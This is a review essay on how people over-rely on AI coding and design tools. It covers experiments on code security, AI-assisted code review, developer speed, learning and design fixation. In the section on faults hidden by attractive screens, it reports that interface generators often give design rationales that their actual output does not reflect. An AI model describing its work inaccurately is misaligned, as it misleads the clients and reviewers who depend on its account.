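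The best-known experiment is reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 33 people worked with an assistant and 14 without one, and both groups could search the web. Of those with the assistant, 21% wrote secure encryption code, compared with 43% of those without it. When asked to add a record to a database, 36% of those with the assistant left it open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary text field.

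People with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure on every task than people without it did. One participant fixed a missing import in the assistant's code, wrote tests that could only show whether the code worked, saw them pass and handed in an insecure answer. Participants who wrote secure answers tended to trust the assistant less. On one task their average trust was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among those with insecure answers, though the 1.5 comes from about four people.

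The headline result is also weaker than its reputation. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security training, the overall difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). After they corrected for running several tests, none of the five tasks showed a statistically significant difference on its own.

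Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had students write a shopping list program in C, where memory errors are easy to make and often dangerous. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one, and the researchers concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks. About 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's code came from the students and 36% from suggestions they had accepted. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, found that code written with Copilot scored higher on security for the harder of their two problems. They suggest that people facing a hard problem concentrate on finding any solution, so the code they write alone is no safer than Copilot's.

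The type of task explains part of the conflict. Safe encryption mostly depends on choosing the right library and settings. Someone searching the web may come across a warning about an unsafe library, but someone who copies the assistant's first answer won't see it. In C, students make plenty of memory errors on their own, so an assistant has less room to make their code worse. The two studies agree here, since Perry and colleagues' one C task was also the only one on which the assistant did no clear harm.

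The participants and their working conditions differed as well. Sandoval's students had two weeks to work on one connected project, with a set of basic tests, while Perry's participants had two hours for several unrelated problems. Sandoval's assistant completed code inside the editor; Perry's participants copied answers from an assistant in a separate window. Perry and colleagues describe Sandoval's model as less powerful than the one they used.

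The studies also differ in what they measure. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers among all participants, including those who never got a program running, while Sandoval and colleagues compared rates of bugs. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that conflicting findings in this field often come from inconsistent methods, and recommend testing whether code works before judging its security. The results of Mousavi and colleagues show that this choice can determine whether an assistant looks harmful or neutral. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, found the wider evidence on code quality similarly fragmented.

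The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues is the newest of the four, and even its model, GPT-4o, is far behind those of late 2026. A current agent would probably avoid many of Codex's mistakes. The findings about people's behaviour may hold for longer. In the oldest and newest of the studies in which participants were asked about their code, they judged it by whether it ran, and most thought it safer than it was.

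### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Many teams now use an AI to comment on code changes before a person reviews them. This risks anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgement towards it. A reviewer who starts from a list of AI comments may check those places and neglect the rest of the code. Researchers who study automation bias call this an omission error.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews. Reviewers worked alone in a third of these and started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers had prepared these starting reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

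ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. Reviewers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%. Reviewers who worked alone also found a median of 50%. If the first group had searched as well as the second and added what they found to ChatGPT's list, they should have done better. Assuming that people and ChatGPT miss problems independently, the combined share would be

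1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

or 71%. The independence assumption is generous, since people and ChatGPT may both find the easy problems. But reviewers would gain nothing only if ChatGPT found nothing that they would have missed.

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone. The assisted reviews were longer and listed more problems, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7. However, two outside developers rated the additional problems ChatGPT raised as less serious than the planted faults. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the code for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8.

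The AI review saved no time either, even when it was complete. Reviewers still had to understand each comment and look for the problem in the code. They kept nearly every comment in the complete reviews and 89% of ChatGPT's. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has written their own. The programs were small, and the reviewers didn't know them. A stronger AI reviewer would also change the result, because people who copied its list would miss fewer problems.

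*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a related effect at Meta, which ran a randomised trial in October and November 2024 in which an AI drafted a fix for each reviewer's comment. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the drafts on the reviewer's screen. Meta designed the trials to detect delays, so they don't show whether reviewers caught any faults through the extra reading. The results do suggest that professionals don't always accept AI code without checking it, at least when it appears under their own comment.

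### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether reviewers are more careful when a label says that AI wrote the code. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and varied which participants saw the label on each passage.

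Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that participants read no more thoroughly, although many said they had. Jump length is an indirect measure of care, and the researchers did not count how many of the planted faults participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped them find more.

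In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The description of each change stated whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author. But engineers rated identical code as better written, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had submitted it.

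Almost all of these engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves, which may be why the label didn't bother them. Some may not have noticed the label, which appeared in the text of the change, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had. Butler and colleagues measured ratings and the number of comments but did not report how many planted bugs people found. The effect of rank still matters for AI-written code, because if a senior engineer submits an agent's work under their own name, reviewers may give the code credit for the engineer's experience even though the agent wrote it.

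At first, participants could submit a review without any comments, and some did so even for code with planted bugs. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

### From the laboratory to one's own code

Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a label or an AI comment from the quality of the code. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the over-reliance rates are. Real developers could plausibly miss more or less than 61% of silent defects.

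Faults were far more common in these experiments than in most working code. Four of the six functions in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were faulty, as were half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used. People who keep encountering faults start to expect them, and one participant in the agent study became more careful after suspecting that the questions contained traps. A developer whose agent has been right for two weeks has no such reason to be suspicious. The sessions were also short, and habits of trust may take months to form.

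Participants had little to lose, though, because they received a small payment whatever they handed in. One said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A developer who will have to fix the billing system on a weekend if it fails has more reason to test a refund. Developers also know things about their own code that participants couldn't, such as which customers get refunds and what went wrong last year.

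That familiarity could make faults easier or harder to catch. A laboratory task comes with a complete list of requirements, and the participant can compare the code with it line by line. At work, many requirements exist only in people's heads, so the programmer may have no written list to check against. An agent may also change twenty files at once, while the participants in these experiments judged one function, one line or one small program.

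A defect missed in an experiment is also not equivalent to a failure in use, because the laboratory task ends when the participant hands in the code. In a company, a colleague, a later test or a customer might still find the fault, and the harm depends heavily on which of them finds it first. Experiments on single programmers can't show how well these later checks work, or whether people check less carefully because others will check too. The research agenda in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still includes controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

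## Experiments on speed, learning and self-assessment

Developers decide how much work to give an AI assistant partly by how much time they think it saves them. If they overestimate the saving, they will hand over tasks they could do faster themselves and get less of the practice they need to check the assistant's work. Researchers have run randomised experiments on both problems.

### Slower with AI but convinced they were faster

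In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of developers' speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers worked on large public software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

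Developers in a trial took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted an even larger reduction. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
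| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The measured result is based on times the developers recorded themselves. They knew how long each task had taken, but never saw the same task done both with and without AI. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about the difference AI made. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

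With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers' estimate afterwards would have been 22 percentage points too favourable.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, which left the AI little to add. Another was the size of those projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A third was the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

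These developers believed that the tool was saving them time and overrated its speed, even though they checked its code and rejected much of it. They didn't trust the code much, unlike people in the experiments with planted faults, who were often confident in code that was wrong. A team therefore can't determine whether its developers over-rely on AI by asking whether they overrate its benefits.

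### Developers who won't work without AI

The 2025 slowdown is no longer a good indication of how AI affects developers' speed. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Among those 10, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

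METR thinks so because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

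Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of a trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 7%.

This reasoning assumes that the developers and tasks missing from the trial were the ones AI helped most. That seems likely, but METR's evidence is mainly what developers expected, and the first trial showed how wrong their expectations can be. Some people may refuse to work without AI because they enjoy using it. One developer from the first trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!"

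METR also had trouble with its measurements. Developers who ran an agent while working on something else found it hard to say how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

### What METR has found since

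METR's later evidence points to larger gains but is weaker, because it has no randomised comparison. METR (2026) used records of seven technical staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate that they had finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January. It called this a soft upper bound on the real benefit, since people who finish the tasks they give to an agent ten times faster don't become ten times as productive overall.

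METR (2026) also surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. The estimates differ partly because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might have it build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

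Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, it gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. But the gap between felt and measured speed needs more evidence. METR knows of only one study that measured both for the same developers, its own trial of 16 people.

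METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concerns the pace of research at one company, not how much time AI saves a typical developer.

### Learning a library with and without help

A developer who finishes sooner may learn less. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had 52 programmers write two short programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Both groups could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

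According to Anthropic, participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who hadn't scored 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by getting stuck. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the non-AI group's errors involved the ideas behind Trio.

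Not everyone with AI did badly. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted participants by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
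| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. People who ask about concepts may simply be more curious or better prepared. The groups are also very small, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. Retyping the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

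Participants judged their learning more accurately than METR's developers judged their speed. The group without AI correctly reported that it had learned more. Some in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Perhaps learning is easier to judge because people can notice when they don't understand something, but they can't see how long a task would have taken by hand.

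Shen and Tamkin, like METR in its follow-up, found it hard to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, even after clearer warnings. For the main study, they used a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the developer Sean Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers assumed. The paper doesn't show that AI made participants slower. It also doesn't show a loss of skill, because they were learning something new and nobody measured whether their existing skills declined. The researchers told them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to stop and study. Developers with a deadline may be in a similar position, but someone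 who will have to use a library for years has more reason to learn it.

### Remembering code and explaining it

Beginners may have more to lose because they are still learning to program. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment with 55 computer science students at the University of New South Wales. The students had 30 minutes for three introductory problems in C and could use either ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features turned off.

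| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time spent | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

Students who used ChatGPT took in less of the code they submitted, but they didn't forget it faster. Straight after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 85% of the other students. Two days later, 41% couldn't recall any of it, compared with 4% of the others.

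Time may explain part of the gap, since students without ChatGPT spent almost 50% longer on the problems. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this because saving time is part of what the tool does. The adjustment would still matter to a teacher, because if time is the main cause, students who used ChatGPT might catch up by studying the code for the eight minutes they saved. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI improved performance but had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

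The recall test didn't let students look at their code, but developers can reread a program when they check or repair it. A better test for that purpose is whether people can explain the code while looking at it. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, with 69 participants (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) in experiments in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each participant did one programming task with AI and a different one without it, with up to 75 minutes per task.

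After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's own code, such as where the code carried out a certain step or why the participant chose a certain approach. The researchers threw out trivial or meaningless questions and marked the answers by hand. They call the ability to answer these questions "code ownership", though the questions measure understanding rather than a sense of authorship.

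With AI, the median share of the task that participants completed rose from 35% to 84%, but the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. The average drop in accuracy was smaller: after accounting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11). Participants also seemed to take longer to answer after using AI, but this result disappeared in stricter analyses.

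The loss of understanding varied widely. Undergraduates answered 82% of questions correctly with AI and 85% without it. The largest drop came on a task in which master's students wrote a set of tests for an existing program. They completed an average of 90% of the task with AI and 46% without it, but answered 55% of the questions correctly with AI and 93% without it. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Losing understanding on this task is also a particular concern because teams rely on tests to catch faults in the rest of the code.

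People who get more than twice as much done also have more code to explain, so a 6-point loss that seems small can leave them with much more code they can't explain. Suppose a developer writes 100 functions by hand and can explain 90 of them. With AI, the developer writes 200 and can explain 84%, or 168. The developer understands more code than before, but the number of functions they can't explain has risen from 10 to 32. Whether that increase matters depends on whether someone will have to change or repair those functions.

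### Are these skills still needed?

Perhaps it doesn't matter if programmers lose skills that AI has. Few programmers can write machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly, because compilers produce it for them. On this view, learning to write Trio code by hand may soon be just as unnecessary.

Comparing AI to a compiler works only if AI becomes about as dependable. Programmers almost never read a compiler's output, but they still need to check an AI's. Shen and Tamkin accept part of the argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because AI makes remembering exact syntax less important. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they consider necessary for supervising AI, and the AI group still did worse.

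The quiz isn't decisive either, because participants took it without AI, while a developer at work can ask an assistant to explain an error. If AI is always available, the UNSW students' 89% may be a better measure of what they can do than their 41%, at least on problems that AI solves well.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more catch more faults when they also have AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, even though participants could question the coding agent. Experience with AI agents didn't help in the same way, which suggests that skill with the tool doesn't replace programming skill. But that study was small, and Kaufman and colleagues found no such link with skill when programmers judged single assertions.

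In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four people who relied on the assistant to fix and verify their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. A current model would probably have fixed the code sooner than GPT-4o did, which would make the help more useful but might leave people with even less to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, since agents require less human participation, but they didn't test this.

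The counter-argument is therefore most convincing for syntax and for recalling particular lines of code, which were part of what the UNSW students lost. It is less convincing for debugging, at least while AI-written code contains faults that AI tools miss. Some employers already train people with this in mind. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester. Harwood wants to train "engineers" rather than "programmers", and has juniors learn to review what AI produces. Senior engineers also review the juniors' pull requests and point out problems that the juniors are too inexperienced to see.

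These experiments were too short to show whether such training works. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after a task of at most 35 minutes, and the UNSW researchers followed students for two days. The UNSW students were novices. Anthropic describes Shen and Tamkin's participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Being new to a library may therefore matter more than being new to programming.

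Field data cover longer periods but can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of learners differ in how they practise, in a way that fits AI use, but its own data don't show that AI caused the difference, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for that evidence. A stronger test would have people learn with or without AI for several months, then give both groups a current AI assistant and compare how many planted faults each group catches.

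## Studies of designers working with generative AI

Design work has few pass/fail tests, so over-reliance on AI tends to show up as a narrow range of ideas, unexamined assumptions about users, screens that some disabled people can't use, or images too similar to someone else's work.

Some of these faults are easy to define, such as a missing map when the brief asks for one. Most studies of designers measure how varied the ideas are, ask people to rate the results, or interview designers about trust, rather than planting such faults and counting how many get through. Many have only 10 to 24 participants. There is therefore no figure from this work comparable to the 61% of silent defects that programmers missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

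### Image generators and design fixation

Design fixation means sticking to features of an example one has seen, which narrows the range of ideas. It long predates generative AI. In classic experiments by Jansson and Smith, people who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs looked more like the example.

An image generator could reduce fixation by supplying surprising pictures, or increase it by supplying more examples to stick to. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues tested this in May 2023 (*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, 2024). They gave 60 participants 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. One group then worked without help, another could search Google Images, and a third could use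 the image generator Midjourney V4, which returned four pictures for each prompt.

Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted the example's features in each sketch:

fixation score = features repeated from the example ÷ 14

A sketch with seven of the features would score 0.5. The researchers also counted how many sketches and how many types of avatar each participant drew, and measured originality by how rarely other participants drew the same type.

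The Midjourney group showed more fixation than the other two. It also produced fewer ideas than the group that had no help, and its ideas were less varied and less original. Participants could become fixated both while writing prompts and while looking at the pictures. Some shifted their fixation from the example to Midjourney's images, which the fixation score would not reflect because it includes only the example's features.

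Writing prompts and waiting for pictures used up some of the 20 minutes, which may explain part of the drop in the number of sketches. The lost time could also have raised the fixation score, if people's first sketches are the closest to the example. Midjourney V4 is also several generations old. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite work by Davis and colleagues in which a different AI sketching tool seemed to help people overcome fixation, so the effect probably depends on the tool and on how people use it.

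### When the first design looks finished

Interface generators raise a similar problem, because their first answer can look like a finished product. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools in a study with 12 designers and 12 product managers from one large software company. Google's Stitch turned a free-text prompt into polished screens. MindSpan, a prototype the researchers built, first had people fill in a form about the user, the goal and the tasks. It then offered several answers to each of a set of design questions, such as what role the app should play in a parent's planning, before drawing rough screens.

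In August 2025, each participant spent about 20 minutes with each tool, designing a stress-management app with one and a weekend planner for parents with the other. With Stitch, nobody started over with a new prompt for a different design. Participants mostly adjusted details such as fonts, colours and layout. A few asked for larger changes, such as a map view, but Stitch did not act on these requests or produced nothing relevant, so the tool was partly responsible for participants staying with their first design.

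Afterwards, they rated both tools from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The difference was statistically significant for each of these statements:

| Statement (shortened) | Stitch, median | MindSpan, median |
|---|---|---|
| It encouraged me to compare alternatives | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| I could explore a wide range of directions | 2 | 4.5 |
| It helped me consider ideas I wouldn't have had | 4 | 5.5 |
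| The level of detail suited this stage of design | 5 | 3 |
| I can use the mock-ups to communicate my ideas | 6 | 4 |

Participants using MindSpan noticed assumptions they hadn't realized they were making. One product manager said it led them to think about the personality of the app's AI, which they wouldn't have done with the other tool. One designer said the early mock-up from Stitch "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement".

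Even so, 19 of the 24 professionals preferred to start from a free-text prompt. Examining assumptions takes time and effort, like any other form of checking. Filling in MindSpan's form took an average of 5.9 minutes of an 18.1-minute session, and some people didn't want to answer its questions before they had seen anything. Many also found the rough screens disappointing.

The tools differed in input, workflow and polish, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Nobody judged whether the designs made with MindSpan were better, and designers may feel they have explored widely when they haven't.

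In interviews, people describe the same conflict between speed and reflection in their ordinary work. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) covers 22 product team members who build software by describing what they want to an AI. They said this sped up their work and let more people take part, but they also reported unreliable code, over-reliance, and uneven trust and responsibility within teams. These accounts don't show how often over-reliance led to a worse product.

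### Do AI-made interfaces all look alike?

In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that when people without design or coding skills have AI build their websites, the sites risk becoming alike, even if each one is usable. Their prompts leave most choices open, so the model determines the layout, the colours and much of the content, and thousands of people may accept the same defaults. In one example, models gave Japanese cultural preference as the reason for a minimalist page, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense pages.

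Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 sources, 50 of them from outside academic publishing, and tried six tools. One tool, Replit, asked for more detail when a prompt was too short, while ChatGPT and v0 produced a finished page right away. The researchers recommend "productive friction", meaning that a tool should ask about its assumptions and offer alternatives before it finishes a design. They didn't measure whether AI makes websites more alike or whether friction would help. The reactions to MindSpan suggest many people would find the friction annoying, at least before they have seen a first draft.

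*Design Theater* (2026) measured the similarity of designs from five interface generators. The designs differed little in appearance and layout, though more in colour. But this doesn't show that people would have produced more varied work, since human designers also follow conventions, often for the good reason that users already understand them.

Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Usable but Conventional*, compared AI-made and human-made designs directly. They gave five tools the same prompt, for a system that helps plan activities for students with autism. A researcher with experience in user-experience (UX) design made five more prototypes for the same purpose. Then 92 students, nearly all in computer science, rated all ten without knowing who or what had made them. They used eight pairs of adjectives, such as "confusing" and "clear", on a scale from −3 to 3. These are the averages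 for each group of five:

| | AI-made | Human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Practical quality (clear, easy, efficient, supportive) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Appeal and originality (exciting, interesting, inventive, leading edge) | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| "Conventional" to "inventive" only | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Highest-rated prototype, overall | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Lowest-rated prototype, overall | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Romero and colleagues conclude in their abstract that generative AI tends to reinforce standard patterns, and Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI-made prototypes are less original. The ratings don't support this, because the human-made prototypes scored slightly lower on originality, and Romero and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either group. The results are better evidence that AI tools can match one experienced person on a first draft. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Leviathan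 and colleagues in which people judged AI-made interfaces comparable to expert-made ones in about half of cases.

The ratings can't show whether AI makes design more uniform. One person made all the human prototypes, so they show little about how much human designers differ from each other. Students who rate a screen as inventive can't know whether the same tool has given thousands of other people a similar one.

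### Faults that an attractive screen can hide

The students also judged whether the prototypes were "clear" and "efficient" from still pictures, but many faults appear only when someone tries to use a prototype. A delete button, for example, can look fine in a picture even if users have no way to undo a mistaken click. According to *Design Theater*, the five tools recognised only about half of the UX principles their tasks required. They failed almost universally at showing users what the system is doing, letting them undo an action or leave, and preventing or recovering from errors.

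Accessibility is also hard to judge from a picture. A picture can reveal pale text on a pale background, but it can't show whether someone using only a keyboard can reach every button, or whether a screen reader, which reads the page aloud to blind users, announces what each button does. Manipulative patterns can be just as hard to see, since a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel may look tidy on every screen. To find such faults, a reviewer has to go through the whole task, preferably as different users would. The ratings in the studies by Romero and Chen don't measure accessibility or manipulation, so good scores don't make these checks unnecessary.

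Interface generators often explain their designs, but the explanations aren't a reliable substitute for checking the interface. *Design Theater* found that roughly one in four of the stated reasons for a design weren't reflected in the interface. For instance, a tool might explain that a progress bar will reassure users when the screen has none. A client without design training may be impressed by the reasoning and not check whether the bar is there.

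A reviewer could catch this kind of mismatch with little effort by comparing each claim with the screen, much as people could check a highlighted path in the maze experiments. But the tools missed about half of the relevant principles, and checking the tool's list won't reveal a requirement that is missing from it, so the reviewer also needs a list of requirements from the brief.

### How trust shifts from one round to the next

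Designers seldom stop at the first result, so their trust can change with each new image. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Liège tracked these changes (Guo, Borghini and colleagues, *Human-Gen AI Co-Design*, 2025). Twelve final-year architectural engineering students each spent an hour designing a home of less than 20 square metres for a relative. They sketched or typed their ideas into a custom tool, in which ChatGPT interpreted the sketches and a Stability AI model produced the images. The students generated images 144 times and made 896 comments related to trust as they thought aloud.

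The researchers grouped the reasons for changes in trust into 23 factors. For each factor, they gave every student a score

(positive comments − negative comments) ÷ (positive comments + negative comments)

and averaged the scores. A student who made six positive and two negative comments about the atmosphere of the images would score (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5. Averaging by student keeps one talkative person from dominating the result.

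Students commented most often on whether an image preserved their idea, included everything they had asked for and reproduced the details of their sketch. They largely agreed that visual appeal raised their trust. Impractical or unconventional designs lowered it. One student asked for an atrium in the middle of the house and received an indoor version that conflicted with architectural norms.

Trust based on visual appeal is a problem if the designer also needs the building to work. Guo and colleagues suggest that the image model learned from pictures people had posted online because they looked good, so it would produce attractive images whether or not the designs were buildable. They also suspect that students commented on practicality only when something looked wrong. If so, a student's silence about practicality could mean that the layout worked or that the student hadn't checked it.

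Ten of the 12 students talked about the tool as if it were a person, with remarks such as "It really likes wooden doors". These students tended to be patient when it failed. One wanted a cabinet between the bedroom and the bathroom, reworded the request after two bad rounds and got it in the third. Another decided that the tool must have hidden the missing atrium behind something, and kept revising the prompt until it appeared. Both got what they wanted, but such patience could waste a lot of time when a tool can't do what the designer wants.

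The study shows what changed these students' trust in the tool, but not whether they trusted it too much or too little, because the researchers didn't measure its reliability. They also inferred trust from reactions to gaps between what students expected and what they got, which makes it hard to separate from satisfaction, since a designer can be delighted by a picture and still plan to check every dimension.

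### Adding verification to the tool

More experienced designers may be more willing to check AI answers. For *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 27 UX practitioners who had at least six years of experience and 15 who had less than three. The senior group questioned the data behind AI answers and wanted to verify them. Some juniors found the answers persuasive and trusted them highly. Others knew that AI could make things up but found checking a nuisance.

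The researchers then built TW-AI, a prototype that adds two steps after an AI gives an answer. In the verification step, the user can compare the answer with the company's own research, with web pages and with answers from other AI systems. In the decision step, TW-AI ranks the answers by how many checks they passed, and the user makes the choice.

Twenty practitioners used at least two ordinary tools, such as ChatGPT and Google Bard, to find one problem with Netflix's interface that was worth fixing. They then repeated the task with TW-AI. After each round, they rated the tools −1, 0 or 1 on five points, including efficiency, control and trust. The total, which could range from −5 to 5, averaged −0.1 for the ordinary tools and 3.65 for TW-AI.

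All 20 participants used TW-AI second, after practising on the same problem, and the researchers who tested the tool had also built it. The sample was too small for a test of statistical significance. Participants did give plausible reasons for the improvement, especially that TW-AI could check an answer against a company's own data, and 12 mentioned saving time. Several also said they hadn't thought to verify anything when using the ordinary tools.

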